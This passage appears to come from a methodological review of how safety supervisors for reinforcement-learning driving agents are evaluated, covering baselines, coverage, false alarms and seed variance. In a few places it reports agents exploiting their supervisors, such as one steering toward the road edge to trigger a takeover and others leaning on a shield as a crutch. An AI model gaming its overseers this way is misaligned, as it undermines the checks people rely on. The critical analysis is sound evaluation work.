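The only baseline is the DQN without a supervisor. The paper does not test a fixed threshold or any other shield, although it argues that supervisors with a fixed threshold perform badly when traffic changes and that CPSS is better because its limit adapts. The results are evidence that some kind of supervision helped this agent, but they do not show whether the adaptive limit contributed anything. The DQN may also have been easy to improve on, because the paper lists "relatively short training horizons" among its limitations.

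CPSS also has privileged information. It uses the distances to surrounding vehicles and the density of traffic, or on the racetrack, the distance to the road's edge and the sharpness of the curve. Task-specific software supplies these values from the simulator, while a real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. The results also include no count of interventions and no measure of progress, such as speed or distance traveled, so a supervisor that simply made the car drive very slowly could have produced similar results.

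The paper mentions "a limited number of seeds" but gives neither that number nor the number of episodes. Its summary table lists a plus-or-minus figure with each collision rate, such as 0.1119 ± 0.0616 for the DQN in merging traffic. That figure is the spread between the four traffic conditions, not a measure of how much the result would change if the agent were retrained. In merging traffic, the DQN's rate varied widely across those conditions, from 0.0254 to 0.1992. In the most changeable traffic, where an adaptive limit should be most useful, CPSS reduced the DQN's collision rate from 0.0254 to 0.0198, or by only 22%.

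The detailed tables contain other oddities. In that condition, the DQN has a collision rate of 0.0254 ± 0.083, a proximity risk of 1.000 ± 0.083 and a minimum distance of 25.41 ± 0.083. Three quantities on such different scales are unlikely to share a standard deviation, yet the same repetition appears in most of the other conditions. Some collision rates also have the same digits as the minimum distances, such as 0.1231 and 12.31, or 0.1992 and 19.92. These may be copying errors. The 91.6% figure is provisional until someone reruns the published code.

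### Benefits during training and benefits at runtime

If the supervisor was active during training, it may have changed what the agent learned as well as protected it. Separating the two effects requires testing an agent trained with the supervisor and an agent trained without it, each once with the supervisor on and once with it off. Most experiments include only two of these four tests.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), for example, trained a toy car to drive around a block. The agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the agent with one never crashed. The shield, which software built from a formal safety rule, was active throughout. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of the agent and the shield, and the agent trained with the shield might have driven badly without it.

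Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, tested their agent without its supervisor to isolate the supervisor's effect on training. The agent controls the accelerator and brake of a car following another on a straight motorway. The supervisor consists of two hand-written rules, or "safety cages", one based on time to collision and the other on time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. Each rule sets a minimum braking level, and the car brakes at the highest level set by either rule or the agent. The headway rule requires no braking above 1.6 seconds and full braking at 0.5 seconds or less. In one version of the training, the agent also lost 0.1 points of reward at every time step in which it breached a cage.

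Over 5,000 training episodes, the agent collided 30 times without the cages and never with them. Kuutti and colleagues then tested each agent without the cages for ten hours, in 120 drives of up to five minutes. They repeated the experiment with a smaller neural network, which they deliberately left untuned to see how the cages would affect an agent that drove poorly.

| Agent, driving without the cages | Collisions in 120 drives | Shortest headway | Smallest gap |
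|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained without cages | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Full network, trained with cages | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Small network, trained without cages | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small network, trained with cages | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The small network crashed in every drive when trained without the cages and in none when trained with them. The full network did not crash in either case. Training with the cages slightly improved its shortest headway but slightly worsened its smallest gap in metres. The effect on collisions therefore depended on how competent the baseline was. Because the cages were off in every test, the experiment does not measure how many crashes they would prevent at runtime.

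Switching off a supervisor that was present during training can also produce an unfairly weak baseline. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, one agent had learned to steer toward the edge of the road so that its guardian would take over. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) describes a milder case from a lane-keeping task in the racing simulator TORCS, where the shield reversed the agent's steering when necessary. The agent behaved riskily, and the researchers believed that it was using the shield as "a crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions. Such an agent will crash often without the shield. Comparing its performance with the shield on and off would then overstate the shield's value, because part of the danger comes from having trained with it.

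Adding the supervisor only after training avoids this problem but creates another. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared both approaches on several simulated control tasks, using shields computed from a model of each system. Agents that trained with the shield learned to work within its limits, but agents that received it afterwards could have habits that conflicted with it, so its interventions interfered more with the task. The experiments also included unshielded agents that lost 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each violation. Larger penalties made these agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

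### A learned safety network in a racing game

Hilleli and El-Yaniv's experiment in *Assetto Corsa* is one of the few driving experiments with a learned supervisor. Their agent received its reward from a separate network that a human instructor had trained to recognise whether the car was in the second lane from the right. The agent trained for 3.5 million frames, about four days of continuous play, and chose a random action 5% of the time to explore.

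They trained three versions of the agent. The first started from random network weights. The second started from a policy that imitated two hours of human driving. The third had the same start as the second and also had the safety network, with the imitation policy as its fallback. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, explain that they had no access to the game's internal data, so they counted an accident whenever the car's speed changed abruptly between two readings. The full table gives the average number of accidents per epoch of 15,000 frames:

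| Agent | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Imitation start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation start and safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

In the first three epochs, the agent with the safety network had 30% fewer accidents, or 20 fewer per epoch, than the agent with the same imitation start, which is the proper baseline. It had 60% fewer than the agent with the random start, but more than half of that reduction comes from the imitation start. By the last period, the two agents without the safety network had almost the same number of accidents, so the imitation start no longer helped. Multiplying each average by the number of epochs gives about 6,460 accidents over all of training for the random start, 6,230 for the imitation start and 3,420 with the safety network. The network therefore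 cut accidents by about 45% compared with the proper baseline.

That figure combines the two kinds of benefit, because the safety network was active while the accidents were counted. The network took control less often as training went on, which suggests that the agent itself was learning to avoid danger. Testing the trained agent with the network switched off would have measured how much the agent had learned.

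The fallback, an imitation policy, would have been another useful baseline if it had driven by itself. It was good enough to rescue the agent, so it might have had fewer accidents than any of the three learning agents. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report only its average reward, which was low (−0.45), partly because the human it imitated had ignored the lane markings.

### Learned risk estimates and an imitation baseline

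In *CIMRL*, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) tested a learned supervisor at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles. CIMRL adapts the risk critic and recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues to traffic. A separate model, trained on human driving, proposes paths that the car could follow over the next few seconds. The critic estimates the risk of each path, and the system discards those above a threshold. The system then rescales the probabilities of the remaining paths, and the agent's policy chooses among them, as Booher and colleagues illustrate in a summary for Nuro's website. If every path is too risky, the recovery policy chooses instead.

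To avoid sudden changes in behaviour near the threshold, the system also divides a path's expected reward by a number that grows with the path's risk. This penalises risky paths even when their risk is still below the level at which they are forbidden.

The public test used Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded drives. The baselines were the path-proposing model MTR on its own and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, without the supervisor.

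| System | Collisions | Leaving the road | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 41.29% | 14.22% | 29.93 m |
| MTR, path drawn at random by probability | 43.28% | 15.39% | 30.78 m |
| SAC | 18.03% | 24.73% | 0.58 m |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% | 1.62 m |

CIMRL reduced collisions by 59% (24.5 percentage points) compared with the better version of MTR, and by 7% (1.3 points) compared with SAC. Booher and colleagues attribute the weakness of MTR, the imitation baseline, to small errors in the car's heading. These accumulate and turn the model's next goals away from the road, so the car drifts about 30 m from the recorded path on average. MTR was designed to predict movements, but in the test it had to drive. Even so, it left the road less often than CIMRL (14.22% compared with 21.65%).

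Comparing CIMRL with MTR and SAC does not isolate the effect of the risk critic, because CIMRL is also trained with reinforcement learning, unlike MTR, and chooses among ready-made paths, unlike SAC. The evaluation lacks a baseline that runs CIMRL with the critic and recovery policy switched off.

A second test used 30,000 scenes that Nuro had selected for difficulty. The test ran in simulation, with other road users that did not react to the car, although the paper presents the results under the heading "Real World". The paper reports these results only as an index, with Nuro's imitation-trained driver set to 100.

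| System | Collisions (index) | Getting stuck (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation driver | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL with learned paths | 82.22 | 54.54 |
| CIMRL with learned and rule-based paths | 87.64 | 16.98 |

CIMRL with learned paths had about 18% fewer collisions than the imitation driver. Adding the rule-based paths made the car much less likely to get stuck but reduced the safety gain. Because the results are reported as an index, they don't show the absolute reduction in collisions. An 18% reduction prevents about 18 collisions per 1,000 scenes if the imitation driver collides in 10% of them, but fewer than two if it collides in 1%.

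### Always cautious, or cautious at random

If a supervisor intervenes all the time, the fallback does all the driving. This baseline is hard to beat when the fallback rarely crashes, and testing it takes almost no extra work. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a highway-env experiment with "gatekeepers", supervisors that switch a car between two driving styles. "Hotshot" cars follow closely and change lanes aggressively, while "Defensive" cars keep their distance. Neither the agent nor the supervisor is learned, because both styles are hand-written rules and the gatekeeper assesses risk by simulating the future instead of using a trained model.

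Each simulated world had 24 cars, 12 under study and 12 as background traffic. Every five time steps, a gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and estimated the risk from speeds, gaps and collisions. It then averaged its estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers. It switched its car to Defensive if the average was above a threshold, and back to Hotshot once the average had fallen well below that threshold. Walters and colleagues ran 1,200 worlds for each of four set-ups: all 12 studied cars always Hotshot, all 12 always Defensive, gatekeepers in 4 of the 12, and gatekeepers in all 12.

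With 4 gatekeepers, the cars crashed slightly but measurably less often than the Hotshot cars. With 12, they crashed as often as the Defensive cars for the first half of the run and more often after that. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the Defensive baseline is "always going to be hard to surpass" on crashes. The gatekeepers' advantage was speed, as for part of the run they kept the cars nearly as close to their target speed as Hotshot driving did. Around step 25, they also scored better than either fixed style on a combined measure of speed, distance and collisions.

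The researchers chose Hotshot as the normal style because it made the gatekeepers' effect easier to see, so an improvement over it was likely. Without the Defensive baseline, the experiment would have looked like a plain success for safety. With that baseline included, the conclusion is instead that a gatekeeper is worth having if people want to travel faster than a cautious driver would and will accept some additional crashes.

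Comparing a supervisor with one that intervenes equally often but at random shows whether it intervenes at the right times. An always-cautious baseline cannot show this because it intervenes far more often than most supervisors. Suppose an agent crashes in 10 of 100 drives without a supervisor and in 4 with a supervisor that brakes in 5% of time steps. If braking in a random 5% of steps reduces the crashes to 7, then half of the improvement comes from braking more, regardless of the situation. For a fair comparison, the random interventions should last as long as the real ones, since one long stop affects traffic differently from many short taps on the brake. None of the experiments in this section included such a baseline.

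### Human drivers

Yan and colleagues also compared their system with ten people, who drove in a virtual-reality simulator with a moving platform under the same traffic conditions as the agents. The system kept a nearly perfect collision-free rate at all six traffic densities, while the human results varied with density.

The agent received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles from CARLA, whereas the human participants had to judge them by eye. The driving was also unusual, with a top speed of 36 km/h for the car under test and starting speeds of about 20 km/h for the surrounding traffic. The ten participants' crash rate is a reasonable indication of how hard this simulated task was, but not of how often people crash on real roads. Estimating that would require far more drivers, much longer distances and a real fear of being hurt.

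## How well the supervisor itself detects and prevents crashes

The crash rate of a supervised agent depends on how often the agent gets into danger and how often the supervisor gets it out. A low rate may mean that the supervisor works well, or only that the agent rarely needs it. Researchers therefore also measure the supervisor separately, either by checking its warnings against recorded drives or by counting the crashes it prevents while the agent drives. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same supervisor.

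### Coverage, false alarms, interventions and warning time

Coverage is the share of the agent's crashes that the supervisor prevents:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{crashes the supervisor prevents}}{\text{crashes the agent would cause alone}}$$

If an agent would crash 20 times on a set of drives and the supervisor prevents 15 of those crashes, coverage is 75%. The false alarm rate describes what happens during safe driving:

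$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{safe moments with an alert}}{\text{all safe moments}}$$

A "moment" can be a single camera frame or a whole drive, and the choice changes the figure a great deal.

The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the supervisor replaces the agent's action. It is easy to measure because nobody has to decide which interventions were necessary, but a low rate may reflect either a careful agent or a supervisor that overlooks danger.

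Warning time is the time between the first alert and the moment of the crash. How much is enough depends on speed and brakes. Since a car braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, it must start braking for a stationary obstacle at least

$$t_{\min}=\frac{v}{2a}$$

before it would have hit it. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which connects a learned monitor to the brakes of a simulated car, limits braking to 6 m/s². At that rate, the car needs at least 1.2 seconds of warning at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h, plus any delay before the brakes respond.

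*RoG-DAgger* (2026) measured how the timing of a takeover affects its success. While collecting training data for a driving model, the researchers let an expert planner take over whenever a collision threatened, then repeated the test with earlier and later takeovers. Taking over later made a successful correction much less likely, while taking over earlier helped only a little.

The fallback can fail even after a timely warning, as Thananjeyan and colleagues found with their recovery policy. Tests of detection alone therefore use recall, the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Recall sets an upper limit on coverage, because a supervisor that acts only on alerts cannot prevent a crash it fails to predict.

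### Learned detectors on recorded drives

Zolfagharian and colleagues built a detector that estimates the risk of a crash from an agent's Q-values. It is one of the few tested on a reinforcement learning agent in traffic. They trained it on 4,000 drives, 222 of which ended in a crash, on a three-lane road in highway-env. They then ran the same agent on 1,000 new drives of up to 30 time steps each. At every step, the detector estimated the probability of a crash, with a confidence interval based on how much the predictions of its decision trees varied. It raised the alarm when the upper end of that interval reached 50%.

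| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that ended in a crash (59) | 40 | 19 |
| Drives that ended safely (941) | 46 | 895 |

The detector predicted 40 of the 59 crashes, a recall of 68%. It also raised a false alarm in about 5% of the safe drives. Because safe drives were much more common than crashes, false alarms outnumbered correct ones, and precision was only 47%.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all drives it classified correctly, was 93.5%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 94.1%, even though it would be useless and this one is moderately good. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other.

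Weighted precision has the same weakness. It averages the precision of the "crash" and "safe" predictions according to how common each outcome is, so the precision of the "safe" predictions gets 94% of the weight. For the counts in the table, weighted precision is 95%, although most alarms were false. The 96.3% precision that Zolfagharian and colleagues report for the tenth time step is weighted this way. They also report a score that weights both outcomes equally, and it levelled off at about 85%.

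On average, the alarm came at the fourth time step, three steps before the crash. In the worst case, it came only one step before. Zolfagharian and colleagues correctly describe their predictions as coming about halfway through the drive, but the drives were short. A stricter rule, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 50%, reduced false alarms only from 46 to 38.

The same method did far better on two simpler problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It predicted all 99 violations in the first and all 132 in the second, usually dozens of steps ahead. Success on such standard test problems evidently doesn't predict performance in traffic well. None of the three tests connected the detector to a fallback, so it didn't prevent any of the 40 crashes it predicted.

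The Crash Prediction Networks of Nair and colleagues take camera images and the agent's proposed action as input, instead of Q-values. The test set contained 9,000 images from two CARLA towns that were not in the training data. A third were unsafe, meaning that the proposed action led to a collision. A separate test used 3,000 images of rainy weather, whereas all the training images showed clear weather.

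| Version | Weather | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Clear | 80.2% | 57% | 77% |
| One image, with a double penalty in training for missed crashes | Clear | 81.3% | 68% | 74% |
| Last ten images | Clear | 87.7% | 74% | 87% |
| Last ten images | Rain | 77.7% | 45% | 79% |

Ten successive images show how the car and the objects around it are moving, which a single image does not. Using them raised recall from 57% to 74%, but each prediction took ten times as long. In rain, the best version missed more than half of the unsafe cases. Nair and colleagues also built a version that estimates its own uncertainty, and this estimate rose from 0.0163 in clear weather to 0.0212 in rain. A supervisor could use such a rise as a sign that its predictions have become less reliable.

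The precision of 87% depends on the unusually high share of unsafe images. The table implies that the ten-image version raised a false alert for about 5.5% of safe images. If only one image in 1,000 came just before a crash, then in 100,000 images the detector would flag 74 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 5,500 safe ones. Only 1.3% of its alerts would be correct. The share would be even lower on real roads, where crashes are far rarer. The networks also predict a collision only in the next state, which leaves a moving car little time to brake.

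A detector does not have to flag every dangerous frame, since one timely alert may be enough. But if the brakes respond to every alert, they also respond to false ones. Designers may therefore require several alerts in a row, which can delay or prevent braking when the monitor misses many dangerous frames. *EvoEye* tests a learned monitor on conventional driving software, not a reinforcement learning agent. In a highway scenario in CARLA, with the threshold set to allow alerts in about 5% of safe frames, the monitor flagged 47% of the frames in the last three seconds before a crash. With a limit of 1%, it flagged 17.6%.

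At the 5% setting, the researchers also counted how many of the 25 crashes in the test set the monitor detected, averaged over three training runs. It detected 81.3% of the crashes when one alert was enough, but 34.7% when ten consecutive alerts were required. SelfOracle, an earlier detector that looks for unfamiliar camera images, detected more crashes than the monitor under the one-alert rule (97.3%) but fewer under the ten-alert rule (12.0%).

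### Prevented crashes and lost progress

Recorded data cannot show what the car would have done after an alert, or whether the error that triggered the alert mattered. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car may drive exactly as before if it mistakes a tree for a street lamp, but may kill someone if it fails to detect a pedestrian. They also cite an experiment in which tests on recorded data missed several safety violations that appeared in simulation.

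Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system. For $n$ test cases $x_1,\dots,x_n$, they are

$$\text{Safety Gain}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[S_{f,m}(x_i)-S_f(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[S_{f^*}(x_i)-S_{f,m}(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Availability Cost}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M_f(x_i)-M_{f,m}(x_i)\big]$$

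$S$ is a safety score for everything that happens from that point on, and $M$ is a similar score for task progress. The subscript $f$ stands for the system without the monitor, $f,m$ the system with it, and $f^*$ a system that makes no errors. Safety Gain is the danger the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the danger that remains, and Availability Cost is the task progress lost by using the monitor.

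Suppose a drive scores −1 for safety if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that an agent crashes in 10 of 100 drives alone and in 4 of 100 with a supervisor. The Safety Gain is then 0.06 and the Residual Hazard is 0.04, which add up to the agent's crash rate without the supervisor, 0.10. If the supervisor causes no crashes, coverage is the Safety Gain divided by this sum, or 60%. Any crashes it causes reduce the Safety Gain, which can become negative.

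Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car in CARLA. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car was supposed to brake when its object detector, a neural network, found a person in its path. A hand-written monitor stopped the car whenever an image had too little contrast or an object suddenly appeared from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with image damage such as smoke, glare and missing pixels. They scored the monitor first by whether it caught the object detector's errors and then by whether it prevented accidents.

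| Scored by | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the danger with very little downside when measured by the first method. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents, about 4 of 8, and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points. The downside was much larger in the second test because a stop ended the drive. A false alarm in a single frame barely changes the first score, but in the second test, a false alarm early in a drive prevents nearly all of the car's progress. This test exaggerates the downside, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm. It also makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents, since the simulated car stopped instantly.

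### From frames to hours

A false alarm rate per frame can look negligible even when the monitor would make a car unusable. The hand-written laser-scanner (LiDAR) monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had a false alarm rate of 0.008 in heavy traffic with their most fully trained agent. That is less than one frame in a hundred, but the simulation ran at ten frames a second:

$$0.008\times 10\times 60=4.8\ \text{false alerts per minute, or 288 per hour}$$

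If the alerts were independent, the car would have less than a 1% chance of going a minute without one. In practice they cluster, because an object that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a typical false alarm lasted one second, the 288 alerts would be about 29 separate false alarms per hour, or one every two minutes. Emergency braking that often would still be unacceptable to passengers and dangerous to the traffic behind.

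Some of these alerts may have been early rather than wrong, because Terrosi and colleagues counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false, even if it was about the obstacle that the car later hit. A useful report would therefore give the number of separate false alarms per hour or kilometre and their duration, as well as the rate per frame.

### Multiplying the crash rate by the coverage

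Coverage is attractive to engineers because it seems to offer a shortcut. A good supervised agent crashes so rarely that measuring its crash rate directly takes an enormous amount of driving. The agent crashes more often alone, so that rate is easier to measure, and simulated hazards can supply the coverage. The argument for combining the two goes like this:

1. Testing the agent alone gives its crash rate, $r$.
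2. Testing the supervisor on the agent's crashes gives its coverage, $c$.
3. The supervisor prevents a share $c$ of the crashes, so the supervised agent crashes at the rate $r(1-c)$.
4. The supervisor stays the same when the agent improves, so $c$ stays the same too. After an update, engineers need to measure only the new $r$.

The third step is simple arithmetic if both figures come from the same agent under the same conditions and the supervisor causes no crashes. The fourth step is an empirical assumption, and Terrosi and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether it can fail.

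The researchers trained one agent to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning and saved it at five checkpoints during training. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four settings of the simulator's random events. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both. They then measured coverage with the replay method described earlier.

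With twice as many vehicles, the results were as follows:

| Checkpoint | Crashes per km, agent alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 |

Between checkpoints 2 and 5, the agent's own crash rate fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. Coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, so the monitor let through 40% of the crashes instead of 25%. The crash rate with the monitor therefore rose by 18%:

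$$0.69\times(1-0.75)=0.1725\qquad\qquad 0.51\times(1-0.60)=0.204$$

An engineer who had measured coverage at checkpoint 2 and assumed that it would not change would have predicted 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.1275 crashes per kilometre, a 26% improvement, but the car became less safe. At all four traffic levels, crashes rose when this method would have predicted a fall, though at the lightest level the increase was slight, from 0.12 to 0.1247. Averaged over the four levels, the prediction would have been 0.1066 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the measured 0.174.

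### Why coverage fell

A supervisor handles some kinds of danger better than others, so its coverage depends on which kinds the agent gets into. Let $r_k$ be the agent's rate of crashes of kind $k$, and $c_k$ the share of them that the supervisor prevents. Then

$$c=\frac{\sum_k r_k c_k}{\sum_k r_k}\qquad\qquad \text{crash rate with supervisor}=\sum_k r_k(1-c_k)$$

Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into large obstacles straight ahead but only 20% of crashes with vehicles that cut in from the side. Without the monitor, an early version of the agent would have 8 crashes ahead and 2 from the side over 100 km. The monitor prevents 7.6 of the 10 on average, so coverage is 76% and 2.4 crashes remain. A later version would have 2 crashes ahead and 3 from the side over the same distance. That is half as many crashes, but the monitor prevents only 2.4 of the 5 on average, so coverage is 48%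 and 2.6 crashes remain.

The formula also shows that if the agent has fewer crashes of some kinds and no more of any other, the supervised car cannot become more dangerous, although coverage may fall. The total rises only if crashes that the supervisor handles badly become more frequent. Some such crashes must have become more common between checkpoints 2 and 5, even though the agent's overall crash rate fell. Breaking down the agent's crashes by type before and after an update would reveal such a change, which its overall crash rate hides.

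### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that coverage can change even when the supervisor stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues present it only as proof that an update can make a supervised car less safe, and it does not show how often this happens. The car with the monitor still crashed less often at checkpoint 5 (0.204 crashes per kilometre) than at checkpoint 1 (0.2784), and the monitor reduced the crash rate at every checkpoint.

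All five versions came from a single training run, so another run might have followed a different course. The agent was also a very poor driver, crashing about once every 3.4 km even at its best, in the lightest traffic. The kinds of crash may change more abruptly in an agent that is still learning basic skills than in a mature system. But a mature system's crashes may be mostly unusual ones, which are the hardest for a supervisor to handle.

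The replay method leaves out two further effects. First, a false alarm can cause a crash. In a real car, an agent might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard in front of other traffic, so improving the agent could cause a new kind of crash. Second, a car that the monitor has kept from crashing may still crash later. Each replay ended where the original drive had ended, so it did not test how the car would handle the next hazard, possibly starting from an awkward position in the middle of the road.

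The LiDAR monitor was hand-written, but the formula for coverage also applies to learned supervisors, because it requires only that a supervisor handle some dangers better than others. Learned detectors clearly do, as Nair and colleagues found in rain. Training on one version of an agent also may not prepare them for the next, a risk that the LiDAR monitor avoided.

### If the supervisor learns too

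A learned supervisor can also be easier to keep up to date, because engineers can retrain it on the new agent's crashes. *EvoEye* gives some support for this. Its software searches the simulator for scenarios in which the monitor makes mistakes, adds them to the training data and retrains the monitor. On unsafe scenarios that the monitor had previously missed, F1, a score that combines recall and precision, was up to 9.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative way of choosing scenarios. But the driving software stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor can keep up with an agent that is still learning.

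Retraining both the agent and the supervisor also removes the constant that the multiplication argument needs, because the agent's crash rate and the supervisor's response to each kind of danger change together. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a similar check that depends on both the control policy and a learned safety certificate, a function that marks out the states in which a system should stay safe. For one of the test systems, the researchers retrained both.

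A hand-written supervisor is easier to correct than a learned one when engineers know what has changed. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use a rule that keeps a simulated vehicle's distance from each obstacle above its braking distance, $mv^2/2F$, where $m$ is its mass, $v$ its speed towards the obstacle and $F$ its braking force. If a heavier load raises the mass by 20%, the true braking distance grows by 20%, and the old rule lets the vehicle get too close. Software can correct the rule by inserting the new mass. A neural network has no such number to replace, so it must be retrained on new examples.

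Collecting crash examples takes longer as the agent improves, as it does with a human overseer. If Zolfagharian and colleagues' agent crashed a tenth as often, they would need about 40,000 training drives instead of 4,000 to record the same number of crashes. Deliberately difficult scenarios, as in *EvoEye*, produce crashes faster, but these may not be the crashes the agent would have in ordinary traffic.

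Training both components on the same drives also means that a hazard missing from the data will be unfamiliar to both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on AI systems in general, recommends that monitoring ideally not share weaknesses with the training methods, since the monitor exists to catch the failures that training did not remove. For a car, this could mean giving the supervisor different sensors, as Terrosi and colleagues did, or different training scenarios.

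The agent may also adapt to the supervisor. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alerts to train the agent would reduce coverage even further. In an extreme case, the agent from checkpoint 2 might learn to avoid every crash that the monitor would have prevented, with nothing else changed. Its own crash rate would fall from 0.69 to 0.1725 per kilometre and coverage would fall from 75% to zero, yet the car would be exactly as safe with the monitor switched on as it was before. Coverage could also be high because the agent had come to rely on its supervisor and learned to drive badly.

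## How much results vary between training runs

Training involves many random choices, such as the neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data. A different training seed changes these choices and so produces a different agent, even with the same code and settings. In driving simulators, the resulting differences can be as large as the improvements that papers report.

In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained a driving agent called CILRS five times on the same recordings and tested each run in CARLA. CILRS learns by imitating a rule-based driver rather than by reinforcement learning. The best run completed 34% of the test drives and the worst 17%. In dense traffic, success ranged from 0% to 18%. All five runs started from weights trained on an image-recognition task, so the remaining randomness in training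 came from the order in which the algorithm sampled the recordings. Results for a reinforcement learning agent also vary because its early driving determines what data it later learns from.

At the time, researchers usually trained one model, tested it three times and reported the spread of the three results. For a published CILRS model in the same test town and weather, that spread was 2 to 4 percentage points, while the standard deviation between the five training runs was about 6 to 9 points. Behl and colleagues therefore recommended reporting results over several training seeds. A different design can also reduce the variation between runs. Their own agent, which received a simplified picture of the road with six object classes, completed between 55% and 61% of drives in each of its five training runs.

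### Where the variation comes from

The agent's training seed is only one source of random variation in a learned supervisor's results. The supervisor has its own seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training examples, so two supervisors with the same design may miss different crashes. The test episodes are a sample, and another set would give a somewhat different crash rate. The simulator may also behave differently when someone repeats a test.

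*Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports this last problem in two simulators. Bullet Safety-Gym, which simulates simple robots and cars, did not produce the same starting position from the same seed. MetaDrive could place different traffic on the same road at every reset, and it kept some of its state between drives if it was left open. After the researchers kept the traffic constant and opened a new simulator for each drive, five repeated drives gave identical results.

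Results can also differ between training runs that use the same seed and settings. Tetteh and Fleming trained two batches of race-car agents with the same five seeds and the same settings. The agents had a safety budget of 25 points. With one of the seeds, the agent finished training within budget in the first batch, with a safety cost of 23.1, and over budget in the second, with 27.0. A common reason for such differences is that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over a million steps.

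Readers can interpret a plus-or-minus figure only if they know whether it covers these sources of variation or something else, such as the spread between traffic conditions in the CPSS results.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

Suppose researchers train an agent $S$ times, test each version on $E$ episodes and average the crash rates. If the episodes are independent, the variance of that average is

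$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{S\,E}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-run variance, which measures how much the true crash rate differs from one trained agent to another. The within-run variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much the outcome of a single episode varies by chance. For an agent that crashes with probability $p$, $\sigma_w^2 = p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a crash rate of 10%.

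Take an average crash rate of 10%, a between-run standard deviation of 5 percentage points, five runs and 100 episodes per run:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{0.05^2}{5}+\frac{0.09}{5\times100}=0.00050+0.00018=0.00068$$

The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.6 points. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 3% to 17%. Treating the 500 episodes as independent drives by a single agent would give a standard error of 1.3 points, half the correct value.

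| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 1.7 |

Running ten times as many episodes reduces the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Even with unlimited episodes it would stay above 2.2, because five runs are only five examples of what the training method can produce. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs reduces it much more, but requires four times as much training.

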